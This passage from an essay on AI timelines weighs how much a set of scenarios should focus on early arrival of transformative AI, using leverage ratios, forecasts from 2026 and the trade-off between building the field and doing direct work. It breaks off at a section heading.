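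Even research aimed at early scenarios can turn out to be irrelevant. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post announcing Cotton-Barratt's paper, asked what such research would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, finding ways to contain AI systems, and compiling good data on human values, but warned that all of it might prove useless. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, appeared in 2017, so a study of the leading designs of 2015 would have missed it. Cotton-Barratt's estimators may have had such surprises in mind when they gave early scenarios a relevance advantage of only 1.5. With a horizon of two years, the advantage could well be larger, though nobody has repeated the estimate.

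In March 2026, Greenblatt, whose views on decision importance were used in the Multiplier post, argued in reply to Ord that most people working on AI should focus on early arrival. He agreed that early scenarios are more neglected and added that they are easier to target because less will have changed. He also expects people to think better about them, because planning for something close makes them consider particular companies, systems and dates. He thinks this protects them from some of the biases of abstract thought.

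Targeting and concreteness are separate advantages. An accurate forecast for 2045 could still lead to vague plans, and a concrete plan for 2028 could rest on a mistaken guess about which company will lead. Concreteness may also make early scenarios less neglected. Cotton-Barratt noted that people like close, tangible problems, which could draw too many of them to early scenarios without any encouragement, although he thought the fear of looking foolish afterwards was probably stronger.

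Greenblatt's remaining point concerns transfer, meaning how much of the work aimed at one world is useful in another. He expects work on early arrival to transfer fairly well to later worlds in most areas and to do little harm there, and says that transfer in the other direction tends to look worse in practice. This makes it less costly to be wrong about the date. Let t be the fraction of its usefulness that later-world effort would have had that early-world effort still achieves if AI arrives late, and let s be the corresponding fraction for later-world effort if AI arrives early. If p is the probability of early arrival, aiming at the early world is better when

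leverage ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − t)/(1 − s)].

If the early world has a 20% probability and work aimed at one world is useless in the other, leverage must be more than four times as high in the early world to justify focusing on it. If early-world work keeps 60% of its usefulness in a late world, and late-world work keeps 20% in an early one, that threshold falls to two times. If both keep the same fraction, it stays at four. So which kind of work transfers better matters more than how much transfers overall. Greenblatt supports his view of which transfers better with general experience rather than data.

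Forethought says that direct work on early scenarios builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But early work can also do harm if AI arrives late. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2026, Ord worried that people in AI safety would sacrifice their principles to please whichever companies are in the lead. That sacrifice might be reasonable if those companies build transformative AI in 2028, but a poor choice if others have replaced them by 2038. Ord granted in the same interview that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. He still rejected the blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

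### What has to come first

Another argument for early dates concerns the order of tasks. Work that would help with an arrival in 2028 has to happen before then. Work for an arrival in 2040 can wait, and by 2029 people will know whether AI arrived on the early date. On this argument, they should prepare for the early date now, and for the later one afterwards if AI has not yet arrived.

But a researcher who spends 2027 and 2028 on the early scenario and then switches loses two years she could have spent on the late one. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving at the end of 2028 and an 80% chance of arriving at the end of 2040. If every year of work is worth the same, she should start on the late scenario at once, because two years of work on it are four times as likely to be useful.

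The argument works if returns diminish. Suppose she has already done one year of work that helps in either world, and each doubling of her total is worth one point. Two years of work on the early world would raise her total there from one year to three, which is worth 1.58 points if AI arrives in 2028, or 0.32 points on average. The same two years spent on the late world would raise her total for 2040 from thirteen to fifteen, which is worth only 0.21 points if AI arrives then, or 0.17 on average. She should start with the early world as long as its probability is above about 11.5%. If half of her early work also helps in 2040, the threshold falls to about 6%.

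The argument from order therefore depends on the same diminishing returns as Cotton-Barratt's first model. Work for 2040 can wait because people will be available to do it later, and r(later) already counts that future work. Giving early dates one multiplier for neglectedness and another for urgency counts much of the same advantage twice.

Some work for late arrival dates can't wait because its stages must follow one another. The latest useful starting date for a task is the arrival date minus the lead time. A safety test that takes one year to develop must start by the end of 2027 to be ready for an arrival at the end of 2028. A programme that needs thirteen years to produce experienced regulators must start by the same date to be ready for an arrival at the end of 2040, so the two tasks are equally urgent.

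Ord's 2014 article compares work that has to be done in order to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be finished before the next can start, so adding workers at the end does not help much. But Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others on his list, because he didn't know how far ahead deep research has to begin, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. If two years is typical, most research for 2040 can still wait until the late 2030s, and the work that has to start earlier is mainly building institutions, careers and other things that grow slowly.

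### Other grounds on Delaney's list

Delaney's 2026 post, the source of the suggestion to aim at about the 30th percentile, lists nine reasons for acting on earlier or later dates. The list is a check on whether the case so far has left out anything important.

| Ground | Claim | Dates favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness | Fewer people get the chance to work on AI safety before an early arrival | Earlier |
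| Predictability | People can better foresee how AI will develop and who will build it | Earlier |
| Firefighting | If the overall risk is low, much of it probably lies in unusually early worlds | Earlier |
| Option value | Switching from early-world to later-world work is easier than the reverse | Earlier |
| Career capital | Many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later | Later |
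| Serial dependencies | Some work needs a long series of steps or many years of growth | Later |
| Political tractability | A future US administration may be more open to AI safety rules | Later |
| Playing to your outs | If the overall risk is very high, success may be likelier in late worlds | Later |
| Flourishing futures | The best futures may need more time for preparation | Later |

Cotton-Barratt argues that neglectedness and predictability favour early scenarios. Option value is a version of the argument from order. The firefighting argument adds another factor, the level of risk. It conflicts with "playing to your outs", a poker phrase for playing as though the cards that could still win the hand will come. People who think catastrophe is unlikely can use firefighting to favour early dates, while people who think it nearly certain can use "playing to your outs" to favour late ones.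 Greenblatt thinks that riskier worlds usually offer more leverage, but neither argument is enough to work out how much an extra year of work would change the risk.

Political tractability separates early from late dates differently from the other grounds. The current US presidential term ends in January 2029, so someone who expects the next administration to be more receptive has a reason to prefer 2030 to 2028. That expectation gives no reason to prefer 2045 to 2030, so a writer who accepts this argument could still set most branches within five years.

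Forethought also considers access to the companies that build AI important, a factor that Delaney's list does not mention separately. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so if one of those companies reaches the milestone in 2027, it is more likely to adopt a new safety method. Forethought expects this influence to shrink if governments take over AI development, and to shrink further if the leading projects move to China. This access raises the leverage of early dates mainly for researchers with colleagues at a leading company.

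## Reply one: most of the probability may lie later

If early arrival is improbable enough, it deserves only a small part of a scenario set, even if work on it can do several times as much good as work on late arrival. The strength of this reply depends on which forecast the writer trusts. During 2026 the best-known forecasts were far apart, and some moved by years within a few months.

### Forecasts from March to October 2026

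In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2030, for AI that matches top experts. Ord's 80% interval ran from three years to a hundred, and he gave about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. In July his median was unchanged, though he said he could not rule out arrival within nine months. Greenblatt's March forecast had a median about five years away, but it was for full automation of AI research, which would probably come sooner than transformative AI in Ord's sense.

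Larger groups gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters between 20 April and 11 May. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's median date for AGI as 2050. The institute uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median would be later without that assumption. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

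A late median is weaker evidence against early scenarios than it looks, because it doesn't determine the probability of early arrival. Suppose two panels both have a median of 2050, but one gives a 2% chance of arrival before 2030 and the other gives 15%. For early dates to fill half a scenario set, they would need 49 times the leverage of the rest under the first forecast and less than six times under the second.

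The recent record of such panels is also poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to trust the panel's date less, though forecasters who misjudge the next 18 months can still be right that much will remain to be done afterwards.

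The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier during the year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding systems were improving faster than they had expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports small changes in August, when Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered both figures from the model's 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

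### The revisions of November 2026

A much larger change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that research progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's version of their model in August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%, even though he was the most bullish of them. All of them now think that full automation of AI research will probably come in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before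 2028.

They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Other simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model, kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and got a median of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, because progress was then accelerating less sharply.

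The evidence behind the revision is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Other researchers moved in the same direction, but they were reacting to the same assessment, so their agreement adds less than several independent studies would. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards earlier dates on the condition that METR's findings hold at face value. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version.

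Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasters are extrapolating from tests that make AI look more capable than it is. He uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's tests would imply. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the only company in METR's assessment, so his findings and METR's could both be correct for the companies they cover.

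Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, partly explains the difference. He estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, AI can complete software tasks about 20 times longer than those it completes in METR's tests. When tasks are picked at random from the work of AI companies, he estimates that it can complete only those a half to a third as long as in the tests. Greenblatt doesn't think the shortfall on ordinary work is growing rapidly, whereas Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work widens every month. If Naam is right, test results increasingly overstate how close AI is to doing a researcher's whole job, and some probability should move back to later dates.

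### How much leverage half a set requires

The threshold formula, (1 − p)/p, converts each forecast into the leverage ratio that early dates need to fill half of a set.

| Forecast | Milestone | Early range ends | Probability | Ratio for half the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March | AI that matches top experts | January 2029 | 28% | 2.6 |
| Ord, March | Transformative AI | March 2029 | 10% | 9 |
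| Ord, March | Transformative AI | March 2031 | 20% | 4 |
| Greenblatt, March | Full automation of AI research | September 2028 | 25% | 3 |
| Greenblatt, March | Full automation of AI research | March 2031 | 50% | 1 |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | January 2030 | 60% | 0.7 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that beats top experts | December 2027 | 35–65% | 0.5–1.9 |

Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts can be compared over nearly the same period. Ord's 80% interval begins three years after he wrote, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival before then. An estimate based on neglectedness and relevance gave work on a 2028 arrival 2.9 to 7.2 times the leverage of work on a 2035 arrival. If that range holds for later dates in general, Kokotajlo's March forecast justifies giving half the set of scenarios to arrival by January 2029 even at the low end of the range, while Ord's forecast does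 not justify it even at the high end.

Someone who can't decide between Ord and Kokotajlo should average their probabilities before working out the ratio. Ord recommends something similar, saying that one could do a lot worse than to mix the distributions of several experts who disagree. Weighting the two equally gives early arrival a probability of 19% and a required ratio of 4.3. Averaging their ratios instead would give 5.8 and make the case for early scenarios look weaker than it is.

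If early arrival is more than 50% likely, the reply counts against later dates. Suppose AI that beats top experts has a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Weighting by probability alone then gives early dates most of the scenarios, and later dates would need 1.9 times the leverage of early ones to get half.

The AI Futures Project's figures need adjusting before a writer uses them this way. In August the group clarified that it forecasts what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a writer accepts a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 on that assumption, but thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow AI enough to prevent that. The probability then falls to 35%, and the required ratio rises from 1 to 1.9.

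A slowdown also complicates the division into early and late branches. If governments agree in 2027 to hold AI back and it arrives in 2040, the branch counts as late, but the decisions that delayed it came in 2027. Readers who want such an agreement have to act as soon as they would in an early branch.

### A set of ten and a single story

Suppose a writer accepts Ord's 10% for arrival by March 2029 and thinks effort does three times as much good in those worlds as in later ones. Leverage weighting then gives early arrival 25% of the set, or two or three branches in ten. That is two and a half times its probability, so the reply still allows considerable over-representation of early dates. To justify a set with mostly early branches, the writer would have to argue that effort does more than nine times as much good in the early worlds.

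If there is room for only one story, the same writer has a harder choice. The median of the leverage-weighted distribution falls after March 2029, because only a quarter of the weight comes before then. A modest leverage advantage that was enough to give early dates two or three branches in ten is not enough to give them the only story.

The writer could choose the period with the largest weighted share instead of the one containing the median, but an early period passes that test much more easily. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives the current presidential term 28% and the next term, the most likely period, 35%. If effort does twice as much good in the current term as in any other period, the current term's share rises to 44% and the next term's falls to 27%. The current term needs a leverage ratio of only 1.25 to overtake the next one, but 2.6 to contain the median. A writer who publishes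 one early story because its period has the largest share should be able to explain why 44% is enough when 56% of the weight is in other periods.

Lifland has a looser standard. He thinks a story can be set in the most likely year if that year falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the writer's distribution and the writer is open about the choice. A story in which AI matches top experts in 2028 passes this test under Kokotajlo's March forecast, which gives a 27% chance of that happening by then. A story about transformative AI in 2028 fails under Ord's forecast, because 2028 is before his 10th percentile. Lifland's standard rules out very improbable dates, but a date that meets it may still be unrepresentative.

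Ord warns against planning only for the most likely period. Someone who acted as if AI were certain to arrive in the next presidential term, because that term has the highest probability, would be unprepared for an earlier arrival and would miss the opportunities of a later one. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it presumes that the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it presumes that they will come in 2027 and has no fallback. A single scenario can lead readers to make either mistake, whatever its date.

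### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for them, while keeping substantial work going for later dates. Betting means committing so much to early arrival that one's efforts largely depend on it. He compares a government that ignores the early dates to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor should prepare for an eruption, but the town also needs plans for the 80% chance that there isn't one.

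Ord does not say at what point a hedge becomes a bet. A writer can judge a particular set by the leverage ratio needed to justify it, which is the odds of its early share divided by the odds of early arrival. At Ord's 10% for arrival by March 2029, a set with three early branches in ten requires a ratio of about 4, and one with nine requires 81. A writer can plausibly defend 4 with arguments about neglected work and clearer targets. A writer who chooses nine early branches but would not defend 81 is betting, even though the set includes a late branch.

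Ord thinks the world at large hedges too little, while the people already working to make AI go well may be betting on early arrival. His evidence about the second group is that calls for work aimed at very early dates greatly outnumber calls for work aimed at late ones. These calls are only a rough guide, though, because people may call most often for the work they think is missing.

He addresses his advice mainly to funders, career advisers and others who shape the whole portfolio. One person can sensibly work only on early arrival while someone else works on arrival in the 2040s. A research team whose scenarios all end in 2028 may therefore be part of a well-hedged field, but a government that plans only around those scenarios is betting on early arrival.

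### Greenblatt's answer

Greenblatt agrees with Ord that the distribution should be wide, but he still wants most people to focus on early arrival. He sees greater leverage there, and he thinks early arrival is likely enough to justify that focus.

His numbers support this better for a five-year range than for a shorter one. Any leverage advantage justifies putting most of the effort into arrival by March 2031. Arrival by September 2028 needs three times the leverage of later dates to justify even half the effort. The argument can therefore justify a set with most of its branches before spring 2031 without justifying one with most before the end of 2028.

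Ord would require four times as much leverage as Greenblatt to place half of a set of scenarios before spring 2031, because Ord gives transformative AI only a 20% chance by then. Part of that gap comes from their different milestones, and the rest from how far each thinks a forecaster should defer to others. Ord argues that when informed people disagree this much, it is unreasonable for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates. Greenblatt says that deferring to other experts would widen his distribution and move his median later, but not by enough to matter much.

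For the five-year range, he is probably right. If he averaged Ord's 20% with his own 50%, ignoring the difference in milestones, the probability would be 35% and the required ratio 1.9. The low estimate of the leverage advantage is 2.9, so anyone who accepts it would still assign most of the scenarios to early dates. The reply is much stronger against scenarios that end by 2028, where averaging the March forecasts gives a probability near or below one in five.

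### Counting the same advantage twice

Weighting by leverage gives early dates too much weight if the probabilities already reflect some of that leverage. People concerned about AI often emphasise early dates because an early arrival would be, in Ord's words, "big if true", not because they expect it. A writer who mistakes this emphasis for a forecast and then multiplies by leverage counts the importance of early dates twice.

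Mistaking a leverage-weighted share for a probability and weighting it again multiplies the odds by the leverage ratio twice. Suppose the true probability of early arrival is 20% and early arrival has four times the leverage of later arrival. Weighting by leverage gives early dates 50% of the set, and weighting that 50% again raises their share to 80%. A reader could easily make this mistake with the Multiplier post, which gives decisions made before 2029 a weighted share of 44%. Treating that share as a probability and applying the same multipliers again would raise it to 73%.

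Writers should be particularly careful with public statements by people who have a message to spread. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved his estimate for AGI to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026. In December 2025, he had put it five to ten years away. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may well believe the new date, since much of the evidence in 2026 pointed the same way. But a writer should use a probability he states for a defined milestone rather than infer one from the urgency of his language.

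Shared evidence can inflate the probability in a similar way. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt in his August estimate of how quickly AI is speeding up coding, so averaging all three estimates counts some of Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement more than once. Greenblatt tries to limit the problem by stating probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. The November forecasts share far more evidence, because a single assessment of one company changed most of them.

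## Reply two: field-building and institutions pay off in longer worlds

Some work achieves far more in fifteen years than in two. If someone spends 2027 founding a research institute and AI arrives at the end of 2028, the institute may barely have hired its staff. If AI arrives in 2042, the institute may have trained many researchers, who have trained others in turn. This kind of work has more leverage the later AI arrives, which contradicts the claim that effort made now does more good in early-arrival worlds.

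Ord, who compared governments that ignore early arrival to a mayor beside a volcano, extended the comparison in July 2026. If the volcano may erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because there isn't time to build earthworks to divert the lava. But if the town plans only for evacuation and then has ten quiet years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

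### Four reasons to start early

In his 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord weighed the problem of nearsightedness against four reasons for doing some kinds of work early: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

Course setting means finding out that a group is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists for one particular risk when it should be training people who could work on several. The gain depends on how long the group would otherwise have continued with the mistake. Suppose 1,000 people are following a plan that makes them half as useful as they could be, and ten people could discover the mistake with a year of study. Correcting it two years before AI arrives gains the equivalent of 1,000 person-years, and correcting it fifteen years before gains 7,500. Course setting is worth more in a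 late world but can still be very valuable in an early one.

Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or organisation lastingly more capable and needs little upkeep, such as the master's degree in the Multiplier post, better time management or political influence. Ord thought it particularly important for an organisation to lower its risk of collapsing or losing the ability to grow.

Growth uses effort now to create more effort later. Ord's simplest example is money, which at a return of a few percent a year would pay for twice as much work after two or three decades. Persuading other people to join can compound faster, and he thought that an hour spent on it early might well produce a hundred hours later. Even at 25% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 21 years, and at 10% it takes about 48. The forecasts Ord relied on in 2014 allowed enough time for that increase at the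 faster rate. Someone who starts at the beginning of 2027 would not reach it until 2047, even at that rate.

Ord expected a movement's growth to slow once it had reached the people easiest to persuade. If the movement then stays the same size for a long time, its growth amounts to a one-off improvement. In his example, an organisation goes from raising $10,000 a year to raising $1 million a year, and stays at that level.

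Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of Ord's skyscraper. He gave a political example in July 2026. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to destroy some of their nuclear bombers in a way the other could check. Eventually somebody proposed sawing the planes in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart in view of the other side's spy planes. Ord thinks this idea was not available at the start, because governments first had to accept destroying weapons they had already built. If an AI treaty has to go through similar stages, hiring more negotiators in the last year would not help much.

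Ord guessed that early research might be worth less than a tenth as much as later research. He also guessed that early work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to later research, building the field would have been about a hundred times as valuable as doing specific research at that time. He still thought some early research was useful, mainly because it could help the field grow, for instance by showing whether a risk was credible or by making the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

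Those guesses assumed decades of warning. With two years left, growth of 25% a year turns one hour of effort into only about an hour and a half, and researchers can see the problem much more clearly. So someone could have been right to build the field in 2014 but be wrong to do so in 2026, depending on when AI arrives.

### Books, fields and movements

Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought lists projects that have their effect only after some years, including a PhD, a major career change, a new organisation and a new research field. He thinks people working on transformative AI probably undervalue such projects, as he once did. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought AI was too close for him to write another, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish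 it and for it to reach readers. Since Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, he calculates that a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

Ord's figure for the loss is slightly low, because most of a book's effect comes after the fifth year and AI may cut it short. His median date is 2038, twelve years after he wrote the essay. If the chance of arrival rises steadily from 20% in the fifth year to 50% in the twelfth, and the book's benefits are spread evenly over those years, it keeps 65% of its value, so the loss is still modest.

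The gains in his other examples are far larger than that loss. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance. Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. But Ord chose these examples because they succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how the average new organisation or field turns out.

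In July 2026 he illustrated the general argument with numbers. The risk that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half. That matters little if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as a quicker one, because even half of a tenfold impact is five times what the quicker project would achieve.

Ord accepts that the present neglect of AI safety favours direct work today, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for both effects.

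### How much a slow project has to achieve

Neglectedness can be added to Ord's calculation. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20% and a leverage of 3, while later arrival has a probability of 80% and a leverage of 1/3. These are the highest and lowest multipliers in the Multiplier post. A unit of direct work now is then worth

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.87.

If someone puts the unit into field-building instead, it achieves nothing if AI arrives early but produces M units of direct work if AI arrives late. Its value is 0.8 × M/3, which equals that of direct work when M is 3.25. Reaching that level takes about five years if the effort grows by 25% a year, and about twelve if it grows by 10%.

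The required multiplier is the odds of early arrival times the leverage ratio, plus 1. Here the odds are 1 to 4 and the ratio is 9. The table changes only the probability of early arrival.

| Chance of early arrival | Required multiplier | Years at 25% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 20% | 3.25 | 5 | 12 |
| 35% | 5.8 | 8 | 19 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 65% | 17.7 | 13 | 30 |

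A project with ten times the impact, like the one in Ord's argument, is worth about three times as much as direct work if early arrival has a 20% chance. At 50%, the two are worth the same. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028 would rule out many slow projects that look attractive under Ord's forecast.

The growth also has to happen before AI arrives. In the 20% row, a project that starts in 2027 and grows by 10% a year breaks even in 2039, so it falls short if AI arrives in 2034. Very late arrivals can make up for this, because compounding adds more each year. Suppose half of the later probability lies six years ahead and half sixteen years ahead. At 25% annual growth, effort grows to 3.8 times its starting level in the nearer world and 35.5 times in the more distant one, so the more distant world provides about nine-tenths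 of the expected benefit. A scenario set whose only late branch is in the early 2030s would omit most of the reason for building a field.

Even when field-building beats direct work, early dates may still deserve a larger share of the scenario set than their probability. Leverage at each date assumes that effort goes to its best use for that date, so a field-building multiplier of M raises the later world's leverage from 1/3 to M/3. At the break-even point this is 1.08, compared with 3 for the early world. Leverage weighting then gives early arrival 41% of the set, down from 69% if direct work were the only option. The early share falls to its probability of 20% only when the multiplier reaches 9, which takes about ten years at 25% growth or 23 years at 10%. At multipliers between break-even and 9, a reader may be right to found an institute even though the scenario writer is right to over-represent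 early dates.

### The size and growth of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The total therefore grew by about 40% a year. Curves the author fitted to data going back to 2010 give lower rates, 21% a year for technical workers and about 30% for the rest.

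The longer-run rates may be too low. The analysis appears to use a single staff figure for each organisation from its founding, which would mean counting 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The size of the field is also uncertain. One reader objected that the count omits academics and Chinese groups, and said the Center for Human-Compatible AI has 18 technical staff, not 10. Another, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. If the 2025 search was more thorough than the 2022 one, some of the 40% growth consists of people the author missed in 2022.

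Money has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders, whose expected giving totals about $1.85 billion for 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. These totals count some grants twice because funders give through one another, and many of the figures are best guesses.

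Three times as much money will not produce three times as much useful work in the same year. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its impact, and the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Some can expand quickly once they have the money. Kairos, which has worked since mid-2024 to bring talented people into AI safety, raised $50 million to cover two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six.

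None of these rates measures what one more unit of field-building adds. Many people probably joined because AI had become more impressive, and would have come without encouragement. If the field would grow by 20% a year without recruiters and grows by 25% with them, the recruiters add only five percentage points. This is a serious problem for the break-even calculation, which depends on how much growth the extra effort causes.

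The history of AI governance gives some idea of how long a new field takes to matter. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that in 2022, about six years after Ord's first conversation with Dafoe, 45 researchers on Google Scholar listed AI governance as an interest. By 2025 there were more than 300. Government bodies have grown faster. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had about 75 people working on AI safety two years later, and the European AI Office had about 50 one year after it opened in 2024. They may have grown faster partly because they could hire people whom others had spent years training. If so, their quick growth depended on earlier, slower work.

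### Limits on compounding

In a longer world, everyone else also has more time to invest. If governments and philanthropists spend more than the example assumes, present effort will have less leverage there. Halving the later leverage to 1/6 raises the required multiplier from 3.25 to 5.5, and reaching that at 25% growth takes nearly eight years instead of five. Cotton-Barratt's second model has the same trade-off, since each extra person today leads to many people later, but each of them matters less in a larger field.

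The recent funding figures make it plausible that others will invest faster. In a separate appeal for new donors, Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from its largest funding partner, Good Ventures. New donors may soon narrow that gap. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation alone to give $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025.

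The return is also limited if the field stops growing. Suppose a field of 1,000 people grows by 25% a year for about ten years, until it reaches 10,000 and everyone willing to join has done so. An extra recruit at the start, together with the people that recruit brings in, adds about 40 person-years of work by then. After that the recruit adds nothing, because the field would have filled up anyway. Had growth lasted twenty years, the total would have been about 380 person-years. With the limit, recruiting someone in 2027 adds no more work by 2045 than by 2037.

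Ord warned in his article for the Global Priorities Project that rapid growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Staff counts don't show a change of values, because they still include people who no longer pursue the original aim. If a field grows by 25% a year but a tenth of its useful capacity drifts to other aims each year, useful capacity grows by only 12.5%. The break-even point then moves from five years to ten, and with the same drift, a field growing at 10% a year never reaches it.

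A movement can also lose credibility. Ord worries in his essay for Forethought that by 2035 people may dismiss concerns about AI risk because so many years have passed without the transformation they heard about. This would hurt field-building most in the late worlds where it is supposed to pay off. He advises people not to say things now that would discredit them if AI takes longer.

Few AI safety organisations are old enough to show how often such failures happen. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical groups, of which only three had closed, but about four-fifths of the groups started in 2020 or later. The two oldest, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical programme on the theory of how idealised agents reason, both closed in 2024.

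The Machine Intelligence Research Institute then turned to advocacy. Its staff, name and donors could serve the new purpose more easily than its specialised research could, which is why Ord recommended building general-purpose resources when the problem is still far off. If half of the capacity built now turns out to suit the wrong problem, the required multiplier doubles to 6.5, or about eight years of growth at 25%. But people working in the 2030s will know more about the problem than people do today. If that makes their work twice as useful per unit as work done now, the multiplier falls to 1.6, or about two years of growth. If both are true, the two effects cancel out and the multiplier doesn't change.

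### Different work, different dates

The dates with the most leverage therefore depend on the kind of work. A safety test designed for today's systems is worth less the later AI arrives. A book has almost no effect for its first few years, while recruitment gains value every year until the field is full. Ord also mentions building a European alternative to a dominant American AI programme, which he thinks would be pointless if AI arrives in two years but might be the most important project if it takes ten.

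A single leverage curve may therefore suit none of a scenario set's readers. In an example with the same 20% chance of early arrival, half the readers do direct work, which has a leverage of 3 if AI arrives early and 1/3 if it arrives late. The other half build institutions, which has a leverage of 0 if AI arrives early and 10/3 if it arrives late. A set for the direct workers would be 69% early, and a set for the institution-builders would have no early branches. Averaging the two groups' leverages gives a set that is 17% early, which is below the probability of early arrival and about a quarter of the share that suits the direct workers.

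Ord thinks people should specialise. In his view, those who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up because AI might arrive first. Coefficient Giving divides its work in a similar way, with one team planning for transformative AI within the next few years while the others hedge across different dates. A writer with a mixed audience could likewise say which readers each branch is for, since a branch that ends in 2028 gives someone little reason to found an institute.

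## Reply three: very early worlds may leave too little time

Founding an institute is slow, but quicker projects can also come too late for the earliest worlds. If most readers need more time to finish their work than those worlds allow, effort made now does no more good there than in later ones, however scarce or well aimed it is.

### The last useful moment

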